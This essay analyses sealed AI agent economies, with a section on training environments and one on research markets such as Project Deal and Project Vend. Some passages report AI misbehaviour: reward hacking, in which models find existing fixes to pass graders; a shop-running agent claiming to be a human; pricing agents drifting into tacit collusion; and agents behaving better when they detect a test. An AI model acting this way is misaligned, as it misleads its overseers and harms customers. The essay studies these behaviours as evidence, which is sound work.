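The rules allowed a surplus. At the average rate, six agents used about 29 units of energy a day, and the three daily puzzles were worth 70. Solving the two with the smaller rewards every day would have kept all six agents running with energy to spare. But the agents solved only 62 puzzles in all, and their total earnings imply that at least 54 of these were the kind with the smallest reward. More capable models might well do better, but the experiment tests survival more than growth. A surplus would only have let the agents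 last longer, because the rules gave them nothing to buy that would make them more productive.

One of its results supports the objection. In the four worlds where running out of energy had no consequences, the agents held 89 contested elections over who would hand out the puzzles. Agents may keep competing for work that brings them nothing they can use. This alone could keep a sealed economy busy, as long as someone kept the servers running.

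Growth also requires agents to put their savings to use, and in the second experiment they mostly didn't. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun put 100 agents in a simulated Nepalese lakeside town with 762 businesses. Money entered only through tourists and a government account, so the researchers could follow every rupee. They gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Nearly two simulated weeks later, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

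Money that reached businesses didn't circulate much further either. When the researchers raised the arrival rate of tourists twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times, but wages barely changed. The agents who owned businesses could adjust their prices but almost never did.

Saving of this kind leaves money idle that could have paid another agent for work, so it is not reinvestment. The town is an imperfect test, though, because the actions Regmi and colleagues list include buying food, working shifts and paying other agents, but not buying equipment or founding a business. Changing the language model also changed every outcome they measured, so the hoarding may be specific to particular models. A designer could probably instruct agents to invest more, which would help the economy inside grow but would give nobody outside a return.

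### What growth is worth to an outsider

Like a sealed economy, agents that fund themselves in the open economy depend on outsiders for chips and electricity. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports limited evidence that such agents can cover their running costs over long periods. One agent it mentions published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Some of the evidence dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. But a full seal would cut off the freelance clients, online platforms and financial markets from which the agents in the paper's examples earn money.

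Qu and colleagues also consider who would get the earnings if an agent paid for copies of itself. The copies could keep everything they earn, share a wallet with the developer, or pay the developer part of their surplus as a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because these match the developer's interests. This is only a prediction, but it agrees with Alexander's point that people don't usually finance a loop that gives them nothing.

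Internal growth might still attract an investor who expects the seal to open one day. Shareholders often buy shares in companies that pay no dividends because they expect dividends later or expect to resell the shares. Suppose an investor who could earn 15% a year elsewhere puts $1 million into a sealed economy that grows by 50% a year. After ten years, the stake would be worth about $57.7 million if the investor could withdraw it, compared with about $4 million from the alternative. The sealed economy therefore offers the higher expected return if the chance that the seal will open after ten years is more than about 7%. If the economy grew by only 20% a year, the chance would have to be more than about 65%.

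So fast growth can make investing worthwhile even if the seal is unlikely to open. If the seal is certain to stay closed, no rate of growth helps. Investors might try to sell their stakes to one another, but each buyer would need a reason to expect a later buyer or an opening, and a full seal would prevent them from seeing any accounts that could support either expectation.

This is a problem for an operator who wants both a strict seal and private money. Investors would be betting that the operator would break its promise to keep the economy closed, and the more the economy grew, the more they would gain from getting the operator to break it.

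### If the agents owned the hardware

In today's legal systems, agents can't really be the investors. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, notes that they have no legal status of their own, and that even an agent behind a shell company or a trust depends on human directors or beneficiaries. *The Robot Economy* (2018) argued for keeping it that way, letting robots trade under contract but giving them no property rights. When an agent "saves", the money normally belongs to a person or firm who, like any other deployer, can't withdraw it.

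Xu proposes to change this by having agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, bid for processor time and negotiate electricity prices directly with producers. He says this would create "closed loops where agents can maintain themselves without human financial intermediation". Agents in such a loop can do without banks and sponsors, but suppliers outside the sandbox still won't accept a closed currency, so the agents would have to earn ordinary money from outside customers or be given it.

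Agents with money of this kind could attract new hardware even if no deployer expected a profit. A company that rents out chips doesn't need to care what its customers produce, as long as they pay. But the economy would no longer be fully sealed, because money would leave it with every payment.

To obtain hardware without breaking the seal, agents would have to make it inside. That would take mines, chip factories and power stations within the boundary, which is far more than a set of linked digital markets. If someone built all this and gave it to them, the agents could own, repair and expand it without sending anything out. They would then be making productive investments of their own, and the claim that sealed economies attract none would hold only for outside investment.

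Even this economy would occupy land and use energy or minerals that people could have used for other purposes. In Korinek's model, these are the resources that nobody can make more of. The agents could grow their economy on its original site as long as they found better ways to use it, but to expand beyond it they would need more land, which its owner would have no reason to give up.

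## Why do AI companies pay for sealed training environments?

AI companies already spend heavily on running agents in closed worlds where nobody earns real money. They buy or build copies of spreadsheets, shops, booking sites and office software, and have a model do jobs in them over and over. This looks like a large counterexample to the case against sealing, because these firms spend their own money on work that no customer uses and that they don't plan to sell.

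Developers call such a copy a training environment. It is a simulated workplace or task in which a model practises and receives a score, so that its developer can improve the model by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), AI companies are betting that a model that learns to do millions of checkable tasks across thousands of different environments will become good at solving problems in general, including open-ended ones that take weeks.

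### From task to trained model

Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. One of the environments they describe is a copy of the rental site Airbnb, which is close to the earlier example of two assistants competing for a holiday flat. Training in it goes roughly like this:

1. The model receives a task, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a given city for certain dates.
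2. It reads a structured description of each page and acts on it by clicking buttons and typing into boxes.
3. When it gives an answer, an automatic grader checks whether the answer is right. If a task has no single right answer, another language model may judge the attempt against a list of criteria.
4. The attempt earns a reward, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to make the steps in successful attempts more likely next time.

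The model tries the same task many times because the method works by comparing attempts. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the method has no better strategy to favour and the model learns nothing. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore want a model to solve a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time. At 3%, a batch of 64 attempts has about an 86% chance of at least one success. At 0.1%, the chance is about 6%, so most batches would waste computing power.

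One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Learning from any one task therefore runs out quickly, as it did in the small model of a firm's spending, but the developer can keep learning for much longer by replacing the task with a harder one.

Developers also have a practical reason to prefer a closed copy to the real site. As Dwarkesh Podcast explains, they want a thousand agents to attempt the same job in parallel, each from an identical starting point that they can replay. Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout, but in a copy they can place as many bad orders as they like. The developer gives up almost nothing by using a closed copy, because the orders were never worth anything.

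### What the environments cost

Specialised start-ups build many of these environments, as do data companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled examples. AI companies also have their own teams, and one founder told Barber and Denain that these companies were doing substantially more of the work themselves. Software firms are another natural source, since they know their own products best.

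The prices that Barber and Denain collected vary widely. The figure for a simple website comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the start-up Mechanize estimated the cost of computing.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | Around $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing power used to train on one task | About $2,400 |
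| Contract with one buyer | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

AI companies usually spend more on computing power than on the task. Much of that computing power goes to running the agents. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* cites a study in which the agents' attempts took up more than 70% of the time in this kind of training. AI companies are therefore running capable agents at scale in a closed setting, which is what a sandbox operator would want deployers to do.

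The first environments covered mathematics and coding, but buyers increasingly want office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. They also want longer tasks that require an agent to use several programs. Their most consistent demand is protection against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model told to fix a bug might look up the solution or find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Graders usually need many rounds of correction before they detect such tricks.

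The main limit on the supply of good environments is the difficulty of managing people. One founder said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that supervising them and checking their work is hard as their numbers grow. Another interviewee worried that contractors would secretly use a language model to write the tasks. A researcher at an AI company complained of "useless bad environments" built on buggy copies of websites. Each task uses so much computing power that even a cheap one can waste a lot of money if it teaches the wrong lesson.

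### Plans and actual sales

The best-known figure for the size of this market is for planned spending. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) still described major AI companies as "reportedly considering" spending more than $1 billion. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, says without giving a source that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on environments and human experts together in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030.

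Figures for actual payments are smaller, and the most recent ones come from sellers. The Information reports that annualised revenue at Fleet, a start-up that sells copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel for training AI, rose from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million a few months later. Sacra's *Fleet*, a company profile, dates the higher figure to April 2026. Fleet calculates annualised revenue by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so its sales that quarter were about $15 million. The Information relies on one unnamed person, and Fleet is one of many sellers.

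Later in 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that American data companies were selling Chinese AI companies roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, only part of which was environments.

The only estimate of Anthropic's actual spending comes from Wing VC, an investment firm with an interest in the sector. *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts that spending in the tens of millions of dollars a year, on contracts signed in 2025, and forecasts that AI companies' spending will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic's spending grew fivefold from $90 million, it would reach $450 million, less than half of the sum Anthropic discussed. The estimate covers outside vendors, so it would miss whatever Anthropic builds for itself.

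These amounts are small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. It is unclear how much of this goes on agents practising in environments, but the share seems to be rising across the industry. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, a product head at the data company Scale AI, says more than half of the company's training work involves reinforcement learning, compared with probably less than a quarter six months before. Spending on sealed training environments is therefore still a large counterexample, although the $1 billion figure remains unconfirmed.

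### What leaves is the model

AI companies pay for sealed training environments because they can take the trained model out, so this spending doesn't refute the argument against full seals. The developer can copy the model's weights onto its servers and use them to serve customers. It can sell an agent that has become better at finding flats, even though nobody needs the flat the agent found in a fake Airbnb.

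Such training can pay well. Suppose a developer spends $300,000 on a copy of an office program, $1,000 on each of 500 tasks, and $2,400 on computing per task, for a total of $2 million. If customers use the improved model in two billion sessions, the developer recovers its money once the improvement adds a tenth of a cent of profit per session. If the weights have to stay in the environment, customers can't use the model and the developer loses the full $2 million.

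Anthropic's revenue fits this pattern. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build frontier AI* (2026), the company took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and much of the growth came from businesses using its models to write software and handle office work. These are also the skills that environment buyers most want to train. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic had about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue left after paying to serve its customers. That money has to cover training and other expenses, and it fell slightly short, leaving an operating loss of $693 million over the six months.

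It is hard to say how much of this revenue the environments produced, because a model also learns from ordinary text and a company's sales depend on more than the model. ChinaTalk credits training after the initial phase on text for the whole improvement from Anthropic's Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. If that is right, practice in these environments probably had a direct effect on a product that customers pay for.

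Training makes the model worth more outside the sealed environment only if its new skills work there. Rane told Kantrowitz that reinforcement learning produces some generalisation, meaning success on tasks unlike those in training, but that there are "fundamental limitations". This may be why some buyers pay fifteen times as much for a faithful copy of Slack as for a simple website, since a model that has learned to use a bad copy may be of little use to a company that runs the real program.

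### A return the developer can keep

AI companies pay for sealed training environments because they keep most of the benefit. Customers can use a model without getting its weights, but once someone publishes a finding about how agents behave, rivals can use it for free.

Exclusive rights to a training environment cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights. That premium may only make up for the vendor's lost sales, if it could otherwise sell the same environment to four or five companies. Still, the buyers who pay it must think keeping rivals out is worth the money. Other firms buy environments without exclusive rights, so training can be profitable even when competitors use the same environment.

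Competitors also get some of the benefit from the environments a company pays for. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese companies have bought the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI, which saves them from paying for ones that don't work. Even under an exclusive contract, the vendor learns which mistakes to avoid when it builds something similar for another client. Rivals can also train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a cheaper technique called distillation. An environment loses value as models improve, so a developer has to earn back its money before the advantage fades. Even so, these problems have not stopped companies from paying for environments.

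### What the money doesn't buy

A training environment is rarely an economy. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy, and whatever the agent did there can disappear once the grader has scored it. The agent doesn't keep its savings from a bargain, and a seller that cheated it doesn't keep a bad reputation. A sandbox economy like the one Tomašev and colleagues describe needs lasting balances and records, because otherwise a virtual currency couldn't reward an assistant for giving way on the holiday flat. Developers can reset environments at will, which makes them good for training but would ruin such an economy.

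The agents in a typical environment also have nobody to trade with, because the thousand attempting a job are usually copies of one model, each in a separate container. Barber and Denain found growing interest in environments where an agent deals with a user over several exchanges, but that user is simulated, not a rival firm's agent with its own budget and aims. Companies also keep their training priorities confidential, which gives them a reason not to train agents where competitors can watch.

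A developer could create something closer to a market by having copies of its model bargain with each other, and it might pay a lot for this if bargaining were a skill it could sell. But once the model stopped improving, the developer would have no reason to keep the practice market running, however well the agents inside were doing.

The work agents do in these environments is also mostly useless to anyone else, often by design. In the copy of Excel that Barber and Denain describe, the grader compares the agent's table with a reference solution, so the correct table existed before the agent began. ChinaTalk explains that vendors buy companies' old code, with its bugs and their fixes, and that developers then test whether a model can fix the same bugs, which engineers have already fixed in the real program.

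There are exceptions. Some environments include AI research tasks, where an agent might find a new method, and developers also reuse successful attempts as examples for training other models. But the billions spent on training would give people very little of the software or bookings they might hope to get from a closed economy.

### Whether training counts as productive investment

One could reply that this spending is still productive investment. An AI company commits capable agents and a great deal of computing power, and gets an asset that earns money. A factory that makes lathes is productive even though consumers don't want lathes, and a trained model is similar. It would be odd to call the spending unproductive just because the company throws away the practice spreadsheets.

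If productive investment means committing capable agents and computing power to produce valuable output at scale, the dispute is over whether the trained model counts as output. If it does, a sandbox closed to money, goods and finished work can attract a lot of productive investment, and the argument against sealing holds only if the model must also stay inside. A full seal keeps the model inside, so the argument still applies to fully sealed economies.

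If output means only what agents make for other people to use, training doesn't count as output. The claim that closed economies attract no productive investment then covers many more cases, including sandboxes that models can leave. But the claim is then of little use for predicting what firms will do, because a sandbox could use billions of dollars' worth of computing power and still count as having attracted no productive investment.

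The broader definition is better for predicting investment, since a developer doesn't care whether its profit comes from a spreadsheet or from better model weights. The narrower one is more useful for judging whether an agent economy would supply anything to people outside it.

A sealed economy whose operator lets only trained models out would appeal to companies that own a model's weights. A shop that rents its agent from such a company would gain nothing from the agent's practice unless the company passed on some of the benefit through a lower price or a better service. Few ordinary businesses would therefore have a reason to join, and an economy made up only of AI developers would lack many of the buyers and sellers that agents will meet outside.

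Even AI developers might prefer to train their agents outside a shared sealed economy. In a private environment, they can choose the tasks, restart whenever they like and hide what they are working on. They would partly give up these advantages in a shared economy. In return, they could gain experience with rivals' agents, which are difficult to imitate. But they can also learn from customers, who pay for the product while generating data. The coding company Cursor, for example, can use its users' data to build training tasks.

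## What is a research market of agents worth, and do its findings hold outside?

If trained models have to stay inside a sandbox economy but findings can leave, a firm may still have a reason to take part. It could learn how its agents bargain, which tricks fool them and what happens when a few hundred of them interact. Companies and universities have already paid for such markets, but most have been small, and their findings don't always hold in markets where people spend their own money.

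### Snowboards and second-hand books

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market the company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got a $100 budget and a Claude agent, which posted offers in a Slack channel, haggled and closed deals without checking with the employee. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. The employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

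Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and honoured the deals from only one. In that copy and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12.

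The employees didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of Opus's and Haiku's deals almost identically, and of the 28 people who were represented by each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred what Haiku got for them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its results.

The effect on the number of deals came entirely from two runs in which no goods changed hands and only information left the market. This suggests that a market closed to goods can still produce a useful finding. But the study runs also benefited from the real one. Anthropic had promised employees that the deals their agents made would be carried out, which gave them a reason to answer carefully and name honest prices in the interviews that supplied the instructions for all four runs.

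The experiment was cheap. Anthropic paid out $6,900 in gift cards however the trading went, because deals only moved money from one employee to another. Anthropic doesn't give the cost of computing, but even if each of the 69 agents had used $100 of it in each of the four runs, that would add only $27,600. Staff time may well have cost more.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes, and sent an agent to trade on their behalf. Each also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the agent's to check how well the agent predicted their taste. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, or about 27 of 45, while guessing would get 22 or 23 on average.

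Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what the agents didn't know about their people rather than to how they traded. It then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. The re-runs needed no new books or interviews, so the main extra cost was probably computing power.

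### Invented customers and invented prices

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) used no human participants in *Magentic Marketplace*. The team, mostly at Microsoft, invented customers and businesses, including a set of Mexican restaurants, and gave each an agent. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It searches a catalogue, questions several restaurants, receives their proposals and pays for one.

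Because the researchers chose what every customer wanted, they could compare each result with the best possible one. Leading models came close to the best result when the search tool worked ideally, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models also strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a fast reply gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. The market supplied no real meals, but people outside it can use its findings and its code, which Microsoft released for anyone to use.

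*Diagon* puts a dollar value on what its agents produce. Its market has 25 agents, which combine five language models with five sets of skills. Over 24 rounds, they hire each other for tasks from a pool of 234, such as editing documents and analysing data. It defines surplus as the value of a task, adjusted for the quality of the work, minus the cost of computing. Surplus per completed task was 1.58 times as high in the market as when the agents did their own tasks.

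The value of a task in this calculation is not what anyone paid for it. The researchers measured what a baseline model spends on the task, multiplied this reference cost by five, and divided by the task's success rate so that harder tasks would be worth more. Each contract covers ten units of similar work, which gives

contract value = 10 × 5 × reference cost / success rate

Suppose a task has a reference cost of 20 cents per unit and a success rate of one half. With the researchers' multiplier of five, a contract for ten units is worth $20. If the agents do the work perfectly for 15 cents per unit and spend another $1 on bidding and checking, the total cost is $2.50 and the surplus is $17.50. But nobody outside has offered $20. The researchers have a real computing bill of $2.50 and a set of finished exercises from existing tests. For the same work, a multiplier of two would give a surplus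 of $5.50, and a multiplier of one half would give a loss of 50 cents.

The comparison between trading and working alone is more reliable than the dollar amounts. Surplus per task was 1.58 times as high in the market, and surplus per dollar of computing was 1.55 times as high, so trading must have used only about 2% more computing for each completed task. The gain therefore came from better work. A different multiplier would change the size of this gain but probably not its direction. The comparison doesn't show how much a sealed economy would be worth to anyone outside it.

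The researchers also saved time by storing each piece of finished work and reusing it whenever the same task came up with the same model and skills. One task can take up to 15 minutes, so running hundreds of rounds from scratch would have taken weeks. The agents still made every bid and payment decision afresh. Reusing work is sensible in a study of trading, but it would defeat the purpose of a market meant to supply people with useful work.

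The next table compares what left each market, and its cost figures are partly guesswork. It includes a simulated Nepalese town built by Regmi and colleagues. The town's 91 runs used 21.5 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), which would cost about $11,000 at an assumed 50 cents per million.

| Experiment | What left the market | Likely main costs |
|---|---|---|
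| Project Deal, real run | Goods, money and findings | Gift cards, staff time, computing |
| Project Deal, study runs | Findings | Computing |
| Project Swap | Books and findings | Staff time, computing for the re-runs |
| Magentic Marketplace | Findings and software | Developers' time, computing |
| *Diagon* | Findings and code | Computing, mostly on small models |
| Nepalese town | Findings and data | Developers' time, about $11,000 of computing |

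### Why the sums stay small

In the small model of a firm's spending, learning is rapid at first and then runs out. The experiments partly support this assumption. *Diagon* ran its standard market ten times, and the agents' average balance varied by only about 6% from run to run, so an eleventh run would have added little. It stopped each run after 24 rounds because wealth rankings and trading patterns had settled by then. Project Swap's many re-runs usefully confirmed something Project Deal's four runs had already suggested, but a firm will usually pay less to confirm a result than to discover it.

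A new question or a new model can restart the learning. When Regmi and colleagues replaced the language model in their town, the agents' median wealth fell by 23%, and the share of agents who moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking rose by 62%. A firm that upgrades its agents may therefore have to repeat its old experiments. Research could then become a regular expense, though each repeat would still cost little compared with running an economy.

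Findings also spread to firms that didn't pay for them. Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that private firms do less basic research than would benefit society, because the results are often useful in places where the firm can't profit from them. Kenneth Arrow added in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a firm will have trouble selling what it has learned, because a buyer can't judge what information is worth before hearing it and has no need to pay afterwards.

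Both problems apply to agent markets. Any shop owner who reads about the first-proposal bias can set up an agent to reply faster, without paying Microsoft anything. Or suppose an experiment costs $1 million and would save each of five firms $400,000. Together they would save $2 million, but none would pay for it alone. Training is different because a company can keep the improved model on its own servers.

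Firms nonetheless do some basic research. Nelson's partial explanation was that a company with many products is more likely to find a use for an unexpected result. Microsoft sells office software and cloud computing and runs a search engine, so it could use findings about shopping agents in several places. Anthropic is in a similar position. It learned that 46% of the people it asked would pay for an agent like the one in Project Deal, and that its leading model gets better bargains than its smallest one. Anthropic sells both models, so the second finding is also good advertising.

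Nathan Rosenberg's *Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (With Their Own Money)?* (1990) gives further reasons. A firm may gain a head start on rivals by making a discovery itself. Its researchers can also understand and judge others' publications much better if they do similar work, so Rosenberg calls basic research a ticket of admission to an information network. Some discoveries are by-products of practical work. Two scientists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, found the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang while trying to remove noise from an antenna.

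A firm can also share its findings without sharing the tools that produced them. Karela Technologies, where Regmi and his co-authors work, released the data from the town and the code for analysing it, but not the simulation platform. Others can check the results but can't run new experiments on the platform.

These motives explain why companies run research markets, but not why they would run large ones. A company that has done enough research to follow its field gains little by doing ten times as much. A head start can be worth a lot, but a company can get one from a short, secret experiment.

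### The same shop inside and outside

A finding is worth paying for only if it holds where the firm plans to use it, which researchers call external validity. Vending machines are a rare case where this can be checked, because the AI evaluation company Andon Labs has had agents run them both in a simulation and in real offices.

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs presented the simulation in *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent received $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered stock by email from simulated suppliers and set prices. A formula determined how much customers bought. The best model in the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, while a person who tried the task once finished with about $840. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because it misunderstood when a delivery would arrive. These results suggest that an agent could run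 a small shop at a profit, but not reliably.

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's instructions to make a profit and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent could search the web, set prices and chat with customers on Slack. Both money and goods left this market.

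The shop lost money. Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes how employees goaded the agent into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and how it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire" the agent to run a vending business, but thought a better set-up and better models could fix most of the agent's failings.

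In a similar case at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* in late 2025, Claude started with $1,000 and went broke by buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money*. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) adds that journalists talked the agent into giving away all its stock.

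The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the models and the shops were different. The office customers were also unusually keen to cause trouble, since a bankrupt vending machine gives journalists a better story than a profitable one. Still, the results plausibly differed because the simulated customers responded to prices but couldn't talk, so they couldn't flatter the agent or plead for a discount. The simulation alone would have provided no evidence of the agent's weakness to such appeals, which lost the office shop a lot of money.

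Designers can add a missing feature once they know about it. Andon Labs, for example, later released *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version in which suppliers may try to exploit the agent and dissatisfied customers ask for refunds. Adding a feature that nobody has thought of is much harder, and real customers are good at finding such features.

### A boom that didn't reach the workers

The Nepalese town has a subtler problem with external validity. The surge in tourists raised business revenue there but barely changed wages, so wages fell from 90% to 20% of revenue. The owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items.

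This result may be due more to the simulation than to the agents, so it may not show that a boom in an economy run by agents would enrich owners and do almost nothing for workers. Regmi and colleagues note that they designed the menus so that prices tend to stay as they are, and that they haven't separated the effect of this design from the agents' own reluctance to change prices. Agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in a run, out of some 28,000 tool uses. The researchers also didn't test whether a reminder that owners could raise wages would have changed the result.

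Their data on conversations shows how easy it would be to misread such a town. Invitations to talk failed 97% of the time with one language model and 95% with another, most often because the researchers had limited how many conversations an agent could be in. Without knowing about that limit, a reader could mistake the failures for a serious lack of social skill. The agents' persistence is still interesting, because they kept sending invitations after thousands of error messages that explained the problem.

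The length of a run also affects its findings. After two simulated weeks, the correlation between agents' starting and final wealth was 0.96, where 1 would mean that the ranking hadn't changed. It was 0.83 in runs of 12 weeks and 0.75 in the only run of 26 weeks. Someone who stopped after two weeks, as many researchers in this field do, would have concluded that agents keep their place in the wealth ranking.

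This is some evidence against the idea that a firm could learn everything useful from a closed market in a week. But longer experiments cost more. Regmi and colleagues planned 30 runs for each condition but, after moving the work to their own servers, ended up with nine, each twice as long as planned. That left fewer runs to average over, and the 26-week figure is based on one history of one town.

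### What a tighter seal does to the findings

Each channel an operator closes removes both some risk and some information. In Project Deal, employees could lose part of their $100 or end up with a snowboard they didn't want, but the market reflected their real tastes. In Magentic Marketplace, nobody could lose anything, but the researchers had written the customers' preferences. As a sandbox economy becomes less permeable, in Tomašev and colleagues' sense, it becomes safer for testing agents but usually less realistic.

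The earlier model of a firm's spending can show what this does to investment. Let v be the chance that a finding from inside also holds outside, and assume that a finding that doesn't hold is worth nothing. If the firm can export no output, it then chooses c to maximise

v × R(c) − 1.2c

With the same fictional numbers as before, the solution is

c = ln(6.6v / 1.2) / 2.2

If every finding holds outside, the firm spends about $0.77 million, as before, and gains $1.52 million after costs. If half of them hold, it spends $0.46 million and gains $0.40 million. If a quarter hold, it spends about $0.14 million, and if fewer than about 18% do, it spends nothing. When the share of findings that hold falls from all to half, the firm's spending falls by about 40% and its gain by almost three-quarters.

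The true effect could be worse, because a false finding can do harm. A company that trusted the vending simulation and opened a hundred shops would have been better off without the simulation. But firms can raise v by testing a few findings outside the simulation on a small scale, much as Anthropic did with the shop in its office.

Firms can also limit risk without sealing the market. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* describes how agents for Microsoft and the bank BNY negotiated a trade in US government bonds. Microsoft told its agent which terms were acceptable. BNY's system controlled what the agents could do and whom they could deal with, and people approved the trade before it went through. Because money and bonds could cross the boundary, the two companies could be sure their agents could make at least one real trade.

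This kind of test competes with a sealed market for the same research budget, and it may be the better choice for ordinary questions. It is less useful for studying disasters, because one unusually polite negotiation provides almost no evidence about how a thousand agents would behave in a panic. Researchers would not be allowed to start a panic in the real bond market, so the main advantage of a sealed market is that they can run experiments there that would be too dangerous anywhere else.

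### Questions that a closed market can answer

Some questions, such as whether pricing agents collude, depend mainly on the agents and the rules, and hardly at all on people outside. To study collusion, researchers need a few sellers that can see each other's prices, enough rounds for the sellers to respond to each other, and buyers who buy less when prices rise. They can produce all of this inside a sealed market. They can also change one rule, such as whether sellers see each other's past prices, and run the same market again, which an economist studying real petrol stations can't do.

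Agents in laboratory markets have already drifted into tacit collusion, and agents selling snacks have reportedly done so too. Futurism ran a headline saying that AIs in charge of vending machines started a cartel after they were told to maximise profits at all costs.

A finding that agents collude in a closed market holds up better outside it than a finding that they don't. If agents raise prices together without being told to, they are clearly capable of it, and regulators have good reason to look for it elsewhere. Agents that compete honestly in the closed market might still collude outside it, where they may run on another model or deal with the same rivals for years. An agent that can tell it is being tested might also behave better than it otherwise would.

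The same reasoning applies to some of the other findings. Bansal and colleagues saw the first-proposal bias in every model they tested, so it probably comes from the models and not from the invented restaurants. In *Diagon*, when agents could see which family of models a trading partner belonged to, they traded mostly within their own family, and neither the quality of work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. A designer would want to know this before adding model-family labels to a real marketplace.

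A closed market is much less useful for finding out how much harm collusion would do. The harm depends on whether customers can go elsewhere, how quickly new sellers appear and whether the authorities notice, and researchers would have to make up all three.

A company that lets agents set its prices might pay well to learn whether they collude, since price-fixing can lead to large fines. But the test would need only the company's own agent, a handful of rival agents and perhaps a few hundred rounds of trading. The company could then shut the market down until it had a new model to test.

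## Can reputation take the place of profit?

A firm that has learned all it wants from a closed market may still keep its agents there if being seen to do well helps its business. Many skilled people work without pay for similar reasons. If firms did the same, the market's operator could reward them with reputation while keeping money and finished work inside the market.

### Unpaid programmers

Volunteers have written much of the open-source software that anyone may use and change. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) gives two reasons why good programmers give their work away. They fix problems they have themselves, and contributing good code may later bring them a job offer, shares in a start-up or easier access to investors, as well as the respect of other programmers.

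Lerner and Tirole call the pull of these rewards the signalling incentive. It is stronger when the right people can see the work, when effort makes a big difference to the result, and when the result reveals a lot about talent. Open-source code does well on all three counts. An employer can read it, see who wrote which part and judge whether the problem was hard. Outsiders can learn much less about programmers whose company keeps its code secret.

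Many contributors to Apache, a widely used program for running websites, took jobs at companies such as IBM that were developing it further. Hann and colleagues studied the wages of contributors to three Apache projects between 1998 and 2002. Contributors with a high rank in the Apache community earned 13% to 27% more, depending on the rank, but making more contributions did not in itself raise pay. Employers apparently valued the community's judgement of quality rather than the volume of work.

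The programmers receive this reward outside the project, from people who know what they did. Reputation can therefore reward a deployer only if information about its agents' performance leaves the sandbox. Under a full seal, outside customers would not hear about an agent even if it became the most trusted negotiator in the economy.

An operator could release an agent's record while keeping its work sealed. In the holiday flat example, the operator might certify that an assistant had closed 500 bookings and satisfied 490 of its counterparts. This is far less than Apache's contributors can show, because an outside buyer couldn't inspect the bookings, the satisfied counterparts would be other agents, and nobody would have stayed in a flat. The buyer would have to trust the operator's scoring and guess whether the assistant's skill carries over to work outside.

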